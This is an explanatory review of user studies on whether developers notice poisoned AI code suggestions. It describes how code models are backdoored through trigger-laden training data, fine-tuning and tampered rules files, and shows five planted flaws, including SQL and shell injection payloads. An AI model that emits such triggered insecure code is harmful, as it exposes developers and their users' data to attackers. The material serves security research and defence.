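# Whether programmers notice poisoned AI code suggestions: what controlled user studies show

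## How a poisoned suggestion reaches a programmer, and what the flaws look like

An AI coding assistant suggests source code to a person writing software. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model that has learned from huge collections of text and code to predict what is likely to come next. Much of that code comes from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish, so an assistant can learn insecure coding patterns by accident. In 2022, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early and popular assistant, in 89 security-sensitive scenarios and found that about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. An attacker can also cause an assistant to suggest insecure code on purpose, by tampering with it. The resulting code is called a poisoned suggestion, and the weakness the attacker chose is the planted flaw.

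Whether the attack works then depends on the programmer. Early research on attacks mostly assumed that the programmer would accept the poisoned code. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) assumed a victim who accepts suggestions with little checking, and cited an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an assistant wrote more vulnerable code than people without one. That assistant, however, had not been poisoned. Two later experiments tested the assumption directly. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) observed 30 professional developers, 20 of whom worked with an assistant that the researchers had poisoned. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) recruited 76 freelance developers and gave three of its four groups a manipulated imitation of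 ChatGPT.

Oh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of assistant. A code completion tool proposes the next piece of code from what the programmer has already typed. For example, after `AES.new(`, the start of a call to an encryption library, it lists possible values to put in the brackets. A code generation tool takes a request in ordinary language, such as a comment asking for AES encryption in Python, and returns a whole snippet. With completion, the programmer is already writing the function and judges one short fragment, whereas a flaw in generated code is inside a finished block whose other lines may all be correct, so the programmer has to look for it. Some products do both, and newer coding agents also edit files and run commands themselves.

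### How an assistant comes to offer flawed code

The best-studied route is through the training data. An attacker publishes code that pairs an insecure pattern with a trigger, a word or phrase that will later occur in programmers' requests. A model trained on enough of these examples learns to produce the insecure code when the trigger appears. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues demonstrated this on code completion models and found that suggestions in all other contexts hardly changed. Overall accuracy therefore stayed about the same, so a company that checks a model only for general quality would see nothing wrong. They also built attacks that affected only some code files, so that only one group of users would receive the insecure suggestion.

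An attacker may need only a few poisoned examples. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of how to trace such attacks back to their source, mixed 20 poisoned examples with 80,000 clean files for most of its attacks, and the resulting models produced malicious completions. The examples were added during fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a purpose. This dataset is far smaller than the one a large model first learns from, so the ratio does not carry over directly to the big commercial assistants.

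An attacker with access to the model can train the flaw in directly, without going through public data, and offer the result for download, for instance on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, this kind of tampering usually raised the model's confidence in the attacker's option from 0–20% to 30–100%.

A more recent route is through the instruction files that many assistants read from a project's folder, which describe the project's conventions. Anyone who can change such a file can influence the code without altering the training data or the model. In March 2025 researchers at the company Pillar Security disclosed that tampered rules files could steer GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a popular AI code editor, towards malicious code, according to the OECD's *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants* (2025). How reliably this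 works is less clear. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote files that presented the removal of defensive checks as good engineering practice, and ran three agent set-ups on 36 tasks with and without them. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. They ran each task only once per condition, so they could easily have missed a modest effect, but their results are far from the near-certain delivery of a flaw that a poisoned model can achieve.

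The route a poisoned suggestion takes makes little difference to the programmer. The suggestion appears in the same window and style as any other, usually in response to an innocent request.

### Five planted flaws

Oh and colleagues planted four flaws in three programming tasks, and Naiakshina and colleagues planted a fifth. Researchers who study poisoning attacks have often used other flaws, such as switching off certificate checks in web requests, but for their user study Oh and colleagues preferred mistakes that earlier work had found programmers making on their own. Code with any of these five flaws still works, so it will pass a functional test, which runs a program on ordinary inputs and compares the output with the expected one.

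The task was to store users' social security numbers encrypted with AES, the standard cipher for this purpose. The poisoned assistant suggested a constant encryption key written directly into the program.

```python
key = b"7bd378093dce12fe"      # flawed
key = get_random_bytes(16)     # safe
```

The key string looks random, which helps hide the flaw, but it is the same in every copy of the program, so anyone who sees the source code can decrypt every record. A functional test that encrypts a number, decrypts it and compares the result with the original always passes with a fixed key. The safe version is easier to get wrong in that test, because a program that generates a new random key and doesn't save it somewhere protected cannot read its own data the next day.

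**ECB mode.** AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and a "mode" determines how the cipher handles a series of blocks. Electronic codebook (ECB) mode encrypts each block separately with the same key.

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)    # flawed
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)    # safe
```

In ECB mode, identical blocks produce identical ciphertext. A social security number fits inside a single block, so two records with the same number look the same in the database, and an attacker who can get chosen numbers encrypted can match the results against the stored ones. GCM mode prevents this repetition by mixing in a value that changes with every encryption, and it adds a tag that exposes any later alteration. In the code, the flaw is visible only in the mode's three-letter name. Both modes return the original number on decryption, and ECB needs less code because GCM's extra value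 and tag must be stored with the data.

One flaw is an SQL query built by joining strings. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Here the program had to fetch the records of all students with a given major.

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = '" + major + "'")   # flawed
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM students WHERE major = %s", (major,))      # safe
```

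If `major` is "Physics", both lines return the physics students. But the flawed line inserts the user's input directly into the query, which allows SQL injection. The input `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every record. The safe line passes the value separately, so the database treats it as data whatever characters it contains. A test could reveal the flaw, because even a harmless value with an apostrophe breaks the flawed query, but only if the tester thought to try one.

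In one task, the program looked up the internet address behind a domain name by calling `nslookup`, a small utility included with most operating systems. The flaw was running this command with `shell=True`.

```python
subprocess.check_output("nslookup " + domain, shell=True)    # flawed
subprocess.check_output(["nslookup", domain])                # safe
```

With `shell=True`, Python passes the whole string to the shell, the system's command interpreter, which treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another. Someone who enters `example.com; cat /etc/passwd` gets the domain's address and then a list of the machine's user accounts. The list form in the safe line starts `nslookup` directly and passes the domain as a single argument, with no shell to interpret it. Semgrep, which makes a code scanner, contrasts the two forms in the same way in its documentation. Python's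 documentation, quoted by aldwinaldwin (2019) in the language's bug tracker, makes the application responsible for quoting special characters when it calls a shell.

Python does not use a shell unless the programmer asks for one, so somebody who has never heard of the option will often write safe code. But on Linux and macOS, the joined string fails with an error without `shell=True`, so adding the dangerous option is also the quickest way to make the error go away.

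**MD5 for passwords.** A careful website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. At login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

```python
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()            # flawed
stored = bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), bcrypt.gensalt())    # safe
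```

A login that uses MD5, an old hash function, works correctly because the right password produces the same hash every time and a wrong one does not. But a thief who steals the database can look the hashes up in precomputed tables or, because MD5 is fast, try enormous numbers of likely passwords. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, give the accepted remedy as a modern hash function such as Argon2 or bcrypt with a unique salt, a random value added to each password that makes such tables useless. Adding a salt to MD5 isn't enough, because the thief can still test guesses quickly. CodePath, which teaches programming, explains in its guide that bcrypt is deliberately slow and lets the programmer adjust how slow.

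### From the screen to the finished program

Several things have to happen before a planted flaw does harm, and the attack can fail at each of them.

A poisoned assistant may never suggest the flaw if the programmer doesn't use the trigger or pastes a complete solution from a web page. This happens often enough with code completion tools to matter when comparing them with generation tools.

Next, someone has to read the suggestion, and checking that code works is different from checking that it is secure. *Insecure by design* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who accept generated code once it compiles and gives the expected result. Its example is a file upload function from ChatGPT that works correctly but also lets a visitor overwrite other files or upload a malicious program. A person can read such a function line by line and understand all of it without considering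 what a hostile visitor might send.

Even programmers who check a suggestion for flaws need to know enough to recognize them. Oh and colleagues asked 238 people, mostly computer science students, to find the vulnerable lines in two code snippets. In the snippet on managing a secret key, 41.2% found the flaw. In the one on AES encryption, 18.5% did, and only 8.4% found both. These respondents knew that something was wrong, which made their task much easier than noticing a flaw nobody has mentioned. Wrong knowledge can do as much damage as missing knowledge. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong* (2017) quotes a participant in a password experiment who was sure that "MD5 with complicated salt is pretty secure."

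A programmer who recognises a flaw can reject the suggestion, repair it, or keep it. Some keep it, for example because they are in a hurry or see the task as just an exercise. Repairs can also be partial. A snippet for encrypting a number may contain both a constant key and ECB mode, and a programmer may change the mode but leave the key. A programmer who rejects the suggestion may still write the same mistake by hand.

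The finished code therefore doesn't reliably show whether the programmer noticed the flaw. Someone who wrote a safe program may have spotted the flaw, distrusted the assistant for other reasons, or copied a good example without knowing why it was good. Counting vulnerable programs measures how often the attack succeeds, but to find out whether programmers noticed, researchers have to watch them work or ask them afterwards.

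Oh and colleagues describe developers as the "final line of defense". When a poisoned suggestion appears on the screen, any filter on the training data and any inspection of the model have already failed, and the programmer is the last person who can keep the flaw out of the program. Repairing the model may also depend on the programmer. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* describes CodeTracer, which traces a bad suggestion to the training examples behind it but starts from a report that the suggestion was bad.

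Professional teams test and review code before they release it, so "final" is slightly too strong. Functional tests offer the least protection. In the laboratory study, all but one of the submissions passed them, including the vulnerable programs, and the one that failed came from a developer working without an assistant. Tests that attack the program do better. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran each solution against an input known to crash the unrepaired software. Between 80 and 92% of solutions passed the ordinary tests in every condition, but in about one in seven pairs of solutions to the same task, one solution passed the crash check and the other failed it.

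Automated scanners catch some planted flaws by matching known code patterns. Bandit, a scanner for Python, warns about `shell=True`, as OpenStack's *subprocess_popen_with_shell_equals_true* explains. Glas and colleagues doubt that such tools will keep up, since generated code can contain a familiar weakness in an unfamiliar form, and human reviewers have more code than they can read closely. Neither of the two main experiments had a scanner or a second person check the participants' code, so a team with a working review process would presumably release planted flaws less often than the participants submitted them.

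## How the experiments plant flaws, hide their purpose and score the result

To see what programmers do with a poisoned suggestion, researchers have to plant one without telling the participants. How they build the tool, recruit participants and score the code affects what the final percentage means, sometimes a great deal.

### A poisoned model or a prepared answer

Oh and colleagues carried out a real poisoning attack. They fine-tuned CodeGen, a code-writing model with 6.1 billion parameters, on insecure code snippets using the method from *TrojanPuzzle*. The fine-tuning took about 28 hours on four graphics processors. They then built an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that sent each participant's request to the model and displayed the reply.

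Participants could use this assistant like any other. They could rephrase a request or ask for another version, and one developer got safer code by asking for it repeatedly. But the researchers had less control over what each person saw. Someone who words a request unusually may never set off the trigger. A fairly small model also makes ordinary mistakes, which can put people off its suggestions for reasons unrelated to the attack.

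Oh and colleagues chose triggers that participants were likely to use: "AES.new", "sql query" and "subprocess". Their instructions told participants to use Python's `subprocess` module, and `AES.new` is the call that the required encryption library uses. This suits a study of how programmers react to a flaw, but it doesn't show how often a trigger would come up in ordinary work.

Researchers can instead fix the answer in advance, either by writing the flawed code themselves or by giving an ordinary model a hidden instruction to produce it. In the 2025 experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues, an assistant that resembled ChatGPT suggested MD5 for storing passwords. This method avoids training a model, and if every participant sees the same flaw, researchers can compare groups that differ only in, say, whether they get a warning. Follow-up questions are harder to handle, because a scripted assistant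 can't answer "is this secure?" and a live model may respond by recommending bcrypt. A prepared answer also doesn't show that an attacker could get the flaw into a suggestion, though that matters little if the study is about what the programmer does next.

### Keeping the purpose hidden

A participant who knows that a study is about security will look for security problems. Any cue that has this effect is called priming. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of priming on 40 computer science students at the University of Bonn, who had up to eight hours to build the registration feature of a social network. During recruitment, all the students were told that the study was about the usability of Java programming interfaces. Half were then told the real subject and instructed to store passwords securely, while the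 other half were given only the cover story.

Of the 20 primed students, 14 tried to store the passwords securely and 12 succeeded. Of the 20 unprimed students, two tried and none succeeded. The primed students were told the study's true purpose and explicitly asked to store the passwords securely, so the experiment can't be used to estimate the effect of a weaker cue.

Participants can still pick up faint cues to a study's purpose. In a pilot run by Yardim and colleagues, a student opened the final questionnaire before finishing the task and read its security questions. The researchers told later participants to leave it until the end, and they kept questions about security expertise out of the opening questionnaire. The task itself can also be a cue. Naiakshina and colleagues compare their students with 307 GitHub users in an earlier experiment, who had to complete one short function for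 storing credentials. Only 17.4% of those users stored passwords in plain text, which Naiakshina and colleagues attribute partly to the short, direct task and partly to greater experience. In an eight-hour project, the other work distracts from password storage.

Oh and colleagues asked participants to imagine they were developers building an application, and did not tell them that the assistant was poisoned. However, all three tasks were short and involved something a security specialist would recognise as sensitive, and some of the specialists sensed that security was involved.

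Hiding the purpose can also bias a study in the opposite direction, because people may not protect data they know is fake. Eight of the 20 unprimed students said they hadn't known that passwords needed hashing and salting. Others said security wasn't part of the task or that getting the program to work mattered more. Some of them might have behaved differently in a job, so an unprimed experiment may exaggerate how careless programmers are.

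One way to deal with this is to hide the fact that there is a study. In 2019 researchers set up a company front and hired freelancers for what looked like an ordinary job. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment but announced it as research. Secure code was submitted by 5 of the 21 freelancers who had no security prompt and 15 of the 22 who had one. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, report that the company front made no significant difference and conclude that researchers may be able to do without it. With groups of about 20, a moderate difference could easily go undetected, but an announced study is simpler to run and easier to justify.

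### Consent, debriefing and containment

People who don't know the purpose of an experiment can't fully consent to it, so someone independent usually has to approve the deception. Oh and colleagues had approval from their university's institutional review board, a committee that examines research on people. Their participants consented to screen and voice recording and knew they could withdraw. The University of Bonn had no such board for computer science during the 2018 study, so an independent ethics officer reviewed the design.

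Naiakshina and colleagues debriefed their participants in person, telling them the truth after the study. Most students did not mind the deception, but some felt that the researchers had judged them unfairly and said they would have added security if anyone had asked. The researchers explained that the students were not at fault, and saw no lingering resentment. Most students said they had learned a lot. This account comes from the researchers themselves, and the students had some reason to be polite to them.

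Oh and colleagues describe no separate debriefing, but their exit interview asked about the vulnerabilities and poisoning attacks, so participants must have learned much of the study's purpose from the questions. Researchers who use a poisoned assistant have a further reason to explain everything, since a participant might otherwise reuse the flawed snippet at work.

The researchers also have to keep people outside the study from using the tool. Oh and colleagues published their extension on Microsoft's public marketplace to make the setting realistic, so strangers could install it. They put a warning in its description and ran the server with the poisoned model only during study sessions, so that an outsider's copy had nothing to connect to. Using a prepared answer carries less of this risk because there may be no poisoned model for outsiders to reach.

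### Who takes part

Students are nearby and relatively cheap, but even they are hard to recruit. According to *Do you really code?* (2021), only 40 of 1,600 computer science students at one university joined the Bonn experiment, which paid 100 euros. Freelancers are easier to find online and write code for a living. Developers employed by companies are the closest match to the people an attacker would target, but few employers will spare them for a day.

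Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith compared students, freelancers and company developers across several password studies. Company developers stored passwords more securely than the other two groups. But in all three groups, whether participants were asked for security affected how secure their code was, and students and company developers both did better with the programming framework that offered built-in support. The researchers therefore recommend students for relative questions, such as whether a warning helps. The choice of sample matters more for absolute figures, such as an acceptance rate.

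The 30 professionals in the study by Oh and colleagues averaged ten years of programming experience. They came from three companies with about 60, 400 and more than 30,000 employees, which the researchers knew through earlier collaborations or personal contacts. Their most common language was C or C++, but the tasks were in Python. They received $12 each for work unrelated to their jobs, so they had less reason than usual to worry about what would happen to the code.

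When studies recruit online, people who can't program may sign up for the money. *Do you really code?* reports tests of 16 screening questions, six of which Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith recommend. But in *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts*, Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) warn that ChatGPT now lets non-programmers pass such tests. They have tried video and audio questions that reveal the key information gradually under strict time limits.

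Researchers can also get more participants by asking less of each one. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked 44 freelancers to review an insecure snippet for storing passwords. This took less time than a programming task and gave similar results on security awareness and the effect of prompting. The method suits this subject fairly well because programmers do something similar with generated code. However, being asked to review code encourages people to look for faults, whereas someone using an assistant is usually trying to finish something else.

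### Three ways to count

Researchers can score the same set of programs in three ways.

```
acceptance rate      = submissions containing the planted flaw from the suggestion
                       / all submissions made with the poisoned tool

vulnerable-code rate = submissions containing the vulnerability, whatever its source
                       / all submissions in the group

excess vulnerability = vulnerable-code rate with the poisoned tool
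                       − vulnerable-code rate in the control group
```

In an invented experiment, 20 people use a poisoned assistant to write a database query. Eight submit the planted flaw, six ignore the suggestion but write their own query that is vulnerable to injection, and six submit safe code. A control group of 20 people without the assistant produces 13 vulnerable queries.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
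|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 8 / 20 | 40% |
| Vulnerable-code rate | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Excess vulnerability | 70% − 65% | 5 percentage points |

All three figures are correct. The 70% describes how insecure the code is, but most of the control group made the same mistake without an attacker, so the poisoned tool mainly replaced programmers' own errors with the attacker's. Similarly, nine of ten developers without an assistant wrote a vulnerable query in the laboratory study's SQL task. The attack can still do harm when excess vulnerability is low, because the attacker knows a constant encryption key that came from a poisoned suggestion but not one the programmer made up.

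Oh and colleagues compared programmers using poisoned assistants with programmers using no assistant, so the increase in vulnerable code they measured combines the effect of the poisoning with the effect of having an assistant. To separate the two, researchers would need a third group using a clean version of the same tool.

Small scoring decisions affect all three measures. Oh and colleagues left out the one program that failed its functional test, so the control group's rates for the encryption task are out of nine. In the 2018 study, Naiakshina and colleagues scored the password storage even if the registration feature didn't work. They counted a solution as secure if it used any hash function, so MD5, the planted flaw in the 2025 experiment, would have passed. They also used a finer scale from 0 to 7, which other researchers have since adopted, including those who collected code from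 138 developers for *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021).

Partial repairs are harder to score. One developer in the laboratory study kept `shell=True` but added a filter that rejects domain names containing either of two special characters. Oh and colleagues counted this program as secure, but the filter allows semicolons, so an injected command could still get through. Counting it as vulnerable would raise that group's total for the task from seven of ten programs to eight.

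### Finding out who noticed

None of the three measures counts the people who noticed the flaw. The developer who added the filter also tried to replace the constant key with a random one, but ran into errors, ran out of time and accepted the constant key. This is scored the same as accepting it without a thought. Another developer, working without an assistant, wrote a safe database query by accident while trying to get rid of error messages.

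In a similar case from the 2018 study, one unprimed student got secure password storage working, accidentally deleted part of the code, could not fix the resulting errors and handed in a version that stored passwords in plain text. Naiakshina and colleagues knew this only because their laboratory computers saved every version a student compiled. The computers also logged copied text and web searches and recorded the screen.

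Recordings can show whether the suggestion appeared, how long the participant looked at it before accepting it, and whether a safe line came from the participant or from a web page. They are especially useful for short flaws such as `AES.MODE_ECB`, which look the same in the finished program whoever typed them. Recordings can't show what the participant was thinking, so researchers sometimes ask people to think aloud. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong* found this less useful with developers than with ordinary computer users because the tasks were long and complex.

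An exit interview fills some of the gap. Oh and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed the vulnerability in the suggestion and, if so, what they did about it. But asking this reveals that there was a vulnerability, and people may claim to have seen it to avoid embarrassment. Among the primed students in the 2018 study, 14 believed they had stored the passwords securely, and nine of them said they would have done so without being told, but only two of the 20 unprimed students had tried. Starting with an open question is safer. In the same study, the researchers first asked whether the solution was optimal, without mentioning security, and two students who said yes changed their minds when asked about security.

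Another weakness of written questionnaires is that participants can look up the answers. Of the 38 students whose screens the researchers could check, 20 used Google while filling in the survey, 14 of them to look up password storage. Some answers about what participants knew therefore reflected what they had just read.

Studies need to record false alarms, meaning rejections of clean code, as well as rejections of flawed code. Suppose one programmer rejects nine of ten poisoned suggestions and nine of ten clean ones, while another rejects six of ten poisoned suggestions and no clean ones. The second is the better detector, even though the first accepts fewer poisoned suggestions. The first rejects clean code just as often as poisoned code, so they can't tell the two apart, and they get almost no use out of the assistant.

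The main experiments don't compare how often participants reject flawed and clean suggestions. The poisoned model returned clean code whenever a request had no trigger, but Oh and colleagues don't report how often participants rejected it. In the 2025 experiment, each participant had only one password task, so there was no separate clean suggestion to compare with the flawed one. The code-review study has the same limitation, since all 44 freelancers saw an insecure snippet. One developer who rejected poisoned code in the laboratory study said he wasn't sure the tool was reliable. Without a comparison with clean suggestions, we can't tell how many others simply distrusted the tool.

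### What ten people can show

Oh and colleagues had ten participants in each group. If eight of the ten accepted a planted flaw, the 95% confidence interval (exact binomial method) would run from 44% to 97%. The researchers could rule out that acceptance is uncommon, but they could not tell whether about half of programmers would accept the flaw or nearly all of them. Even if all ten accepted it, the interval would extend down to 69%.

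With ten people per group, only large differences between groups are statistically significant. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, the difference between eight out of ten and three out of ten is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07), while the difference between eight and two is (p = 0.02). If the true rates were 80% and 40%, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in four. Differences between smaller subgroups are even harder to detect. Each group in the laboratory study had four security specialists and six other developers, and even a difference between four out of four and two out of six would not be significant (p = 0.08).

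Doubling the size of the groups helps only somewhat. With 20 students on each side, Naiakshina and colleagues could easily detect the effect of priming, but their interval for the increase in the odds of attempting security ran from 3 times to 220 times. In the same study, 75% of students with one programming framework and 55% with the other produced a working program. The difference was not significant, and the researchers calculated that their test had only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

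Oh and colleagues got more data from their 30 participants by scoring four flaws per person. Their test of whether the three groups differed gives a chi-square value of 15.5, which matches pooling all 118 scored outcomes as if each came from a different person. But a cautious developer is likely to be cautious in every task, so four outcomes from one person carry less information than one outcome from each of four people, and the reported p-value is probably too small. The difference between the two kinds of assistant is still large when counted by person. Seven of the ten developers with the code generation tool submitted all four planted flaws, and none of the ten with the code completion tool did.

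## The laboratory study with a poisoned assistant

The 30 professionals in the study by Oh and colleagues worked in three groups of ten. One group had a poisoned code generation tool, another had a poisoned code completion tool, and a control group had no assistant. To keep the groups comparable, the researchers divided each company's staff and the security specialists evenly among them. Participants could also search the web, which turned out to be very important.

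Everyone received skeleton code, a partly written program whose main function they had to complete. They did the encryption, database and domain-lookup tasks in random order. The encryption task contained two of the four planted flaws, the constant key and ECB mode.

The generation tool showed its suggestion in a window, and the developer could copy, change or ignore it. The researchers had cut the model's response time from 7.7 seconds to 2.2 and set the model to vary its answers, as commercial assistants do. Both tools used the same poisoned model, so any difference between these two groups, apart from chance, came from how the tools presented suggestions and how people worked with them.

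### What the developers submitted

For each flaw, Oh and colleagues recorded whether the submitted code was vulnerable and whether the developer had taken the flaw from the tool. The table below gives the vulnerable-code rate, with the acceptance rate in brackets.

| Planted flaw | Code generation tool | Code completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
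| ECB mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Shell command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The generation group produced 34 vulnerable results out of a possible 40, and 33 of them came from the tool. The completion group produced 24, of which 13 came from the tool and 11 were the developers' own mistakes. The control group produced 16 out of a possible 38. Its possible total was lower because one developer did not get the encryption program to work.

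Developers with the generation tool almost never made a mistake of their own because they took most of their code from the tool. In the completion group, nearly half of the vulnerabilities were unrelated to the attack.

### Where the poisoning made a difference

The next table gives the excess vulnerability in percentage points, with p-values from Fisher's exact test applied to one flaw at a time.

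| Planted flaw | Generation tool: excess | p | Completion tool: excess | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant key | 56 | 0.011 | 36 | 0.17 |
| ECB mode | 69 | 0.005 | 19 | 0.58 |
| SQL injection | 0 | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| Shell command | 50 | 0.07 | 30 | 0.35 |

The generation tool did the most damage on tasks where developers without it tended to produce safe code. Those developers usually did so without thinking much about security, by copying a good example or keeping a safe default.

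The encryption task is the clearest case. Nearly everyone in the control group searched the web for a way to encrypt data in Python, and four started from the same page. Its example generated a random key and used EAX, a secure mode. Four of the five people in the control group who submitted a random key had used this page. Two others chose EAX because the encryption library's official documentation recommended it. Most people in the generation group asked the tool first, and it gave them a constant key and ECB.

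The 56-point excess for the constant key therefore depends a good deal on one web page. If its example had used a fixed key and the same four people had copied it, eight of the nine working programs in the control group would have had a constant key, and the excess would have been 11 points. The control group's results reflect the web pages that developers found through search at the time, which may be better or worse for another task or in another year.

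The encryption code that counted as secure also varied in strength. In *ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, the slides for their conference talk, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2024) grouped encryption modes by the kind of attack they withstand. EAX and CCM hide the data and reveal whether anyone has altered it, while CBC and CTR only hide it. Six of the nine control developers used EAX. Three developers in the completion group used EAX, and four used CBC or CTR. These four avoided the planted flaw but submitted weaker encryption than most of the control group.

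In the shell command task, eight of the ten control developers called Python's `subprocess` module without considering the `shell` option, which is off by default, so their code was safe. The generation tool suggested code with the option switched on, and seven developers submitted the vulnerable command.

The database task had no such protection. Nine of the ten control developers wrote a vulnerable query themselves by joining the user's input into it, so the poisoned tool could raise the rate by at most ten percentage points. All nine vulnerable queries in the generation group came from the tool, an acceptance rate of 90%, but on this evidence the developers would have written much the same thing without it. In the completion group, eight people submitted a vulnerable query. Three took it from the suggestion, and five typed it themselves or got it from the web.

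Unfamiliarity with SQL doesn't explain this result. In the exit interviews, participants were more confident about the SQL task than about the other two, because most of them used SQL regularly at work. Many had presumably written queries this way for years, since such queries return the right records. An attacker would not have needed to poison a model to get injectable queries from developers like these. The difference of zero is still only an estimate. With ten people in each group, its 95% confidence interval (Newcombe's method) runs from about −32 to +32 percentage points.

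### How certain the differences are

Fisher's test treats each person as one observation per flaw, which suits this design. Two of the four comparisons between the generation group and the control group are significant at the usual 5% level. Both remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and lowers it here to 0.0125, though the constant key only just passes. The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. For the constant key, the excess is 56 points, with an interval from about 15 to 81.

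The result for the shell command depends on how Oh and colleagues scored one developer, G7, who kept `shell=True` and added an incomplete filter. If that program counts as vulnerable, the comparison becomes eight out of ten against two out of ten, and the p-value falls from 0.07 to 0.02.

None of the differences between the completion group and the control group is close to statistically significant. Three of the four are in the direction of more vulnerabilities with the tool, so it may well have done some harm, but ten people are too few to show it.

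The published analysis suggests much more certainty than this, because Oh and colleagues pooled the four flaws in their chi-square tests. One test compared the three groups for vulnerable code. Another compared how often developers accepted the planted flaw from each of the two tools, which was 33 times out of 40 for one and 13 out of 40 for the other, and gave a chi-square value of 20.5. If the 80 outcomes were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about six times in a million.

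But that comparison included only 20 people, and one person's outcomes are not independent. For instance, a developer who pastes the encryption snippet gets both the constant key and ECB mode, but the test counts them as two separate decisions.

One way to avoid the problem is to count the flaws each person accepted and compare these totals between the two groups. On average, developers accepted 3.3 of the four planted flaws with the generation tool and 1.3 with the completion tool. An exact permutation test assigns the people to the two groups in every possible way and counts how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the one observed. Recalculating from the individual results in this way gives a p-value of about 0.003 for the difference between the tools.

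The same test on the number of vulnerable results per person gives a p-value of about 0.006 for the generation group against the control group, leaving out the developer whose encryption program failed, and 0.25 for the completion group against the control group. The main finding about the generation tool holds up, though its p-value is several hundred times larger than the pooled one. The conference slides conclude more broadly that developers with AI assistants are more likely to write insecure code than developers without them. The data support this for the poisoned generation tool but are inconclusive for the poisoned completion tool.

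### Why the completion tool did less harm

Most developers with the completion tool began with a web search, because a tool that proposes the next argument of a function isn't much help to someone who doesn't yet know which function to call. By the time the tool could suggest anything, they often already had a complete solution.

In the screen recordings, Oh and colleagues saw five of the ten developers copy code from a web page and paste it into the editor. The completion tool reacts to typing, so the trigger had no effect on pasted code. Three others typed out an example they had found on the web, in some cases because the page prevented copying. The tool could make suggestions while they typed, but these developers already knew what the next word should be and often ignored the suggestions.

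In both cases the attack failed for reasons that had little to do with developers noticing it. The acceptance rate of 30 to 40% is a share of all submissions, including those from developers who never saw the planted flaw. Oh and colleagues do not report how many developers saw each flaw, so readers cannot calculate the acceptance rate among those developers, which could be much higher.

One session shows how a developer can come to accept an insecure suggestion. C8, a security specialist, had chosen CBC, a secure mode, and then ran into an error caused by an unfinished function call and unrelated to the mode. While he was trying to fix it, the tool suggested ECB, which is insecure, and he accepted. When the program then reported an error about the key length, he accepted the tool's constant key as well. He said afterwards, "I just used the code that the tool suggested", and explained that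 he had trusted it to supply a key of the right length.

Most of the ten participants in the generation group wrote a short request, such as "Generate AES encryption", skimmed the reply to see whether the logic looked right, and ran it. If the output was what they expected, they submitted the code. Four of the ten weren't confident that they understood what they submitted. The group nevertheless gave all three tasks the lowest difficulty ratings of the three groups, and every member rated the domain lookup "very easy". In the survey that Oh and colleagues had run beforehand, respondents trusted completion tools more than generation tools, which would have suggested the opposite outcome.

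In their slides, Oh and colleagues recommend that assistants give developers skeleton code and official documentation for security-related functions, so that developers can't paste a finished answer without reviewing it. The completion group's behaviour gives this idea some support, though the study didn't test it. Developers who have to assemble the code themselves consult other sources, and an attacker would have to poison those sources too. But the completion group also made 11 mistakes of its own, so the method would only be as safe as the sources developers consult.

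### The three developers who did something else

The seven cases in which someone in the generation group did not submit the planted flaw came from three people, G6, G7 and G10, who had different reasons.

G6, who did not work in security, did the domain lookup without opening the tool. She had noticed during an earlier task that once she saw a suggestion, she stopped considering other solutions. In the encryption task, she used the tool's code and changed the mode from ECB to CCM but kept the constant key. She also accepted the vulnerable database query.

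G7, a security specialist, came closest to resisting the attack. Besides adding the filter and trying to replace the constant key, G7 rewrote the database query as a prepared statement, which passes the input separately from the command. The replacement key was a hash of the current time, which would have been weak even if it had worked, because an attacker who knows roughly when the program ran can try all the likely times. G7 also left ECB mode in place.

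G10, another security specialist, was the developer who wasn't sure the tool was reliable. He rejected its code for encryption and for the domain lookup, but said he would have been happy to use it if he had known such tools worked. His reason for avoiding those two planted flaws would therefore disappear as assistants improve. He wrote his own constant key for the encryption, and he accepted the vulnerable query.

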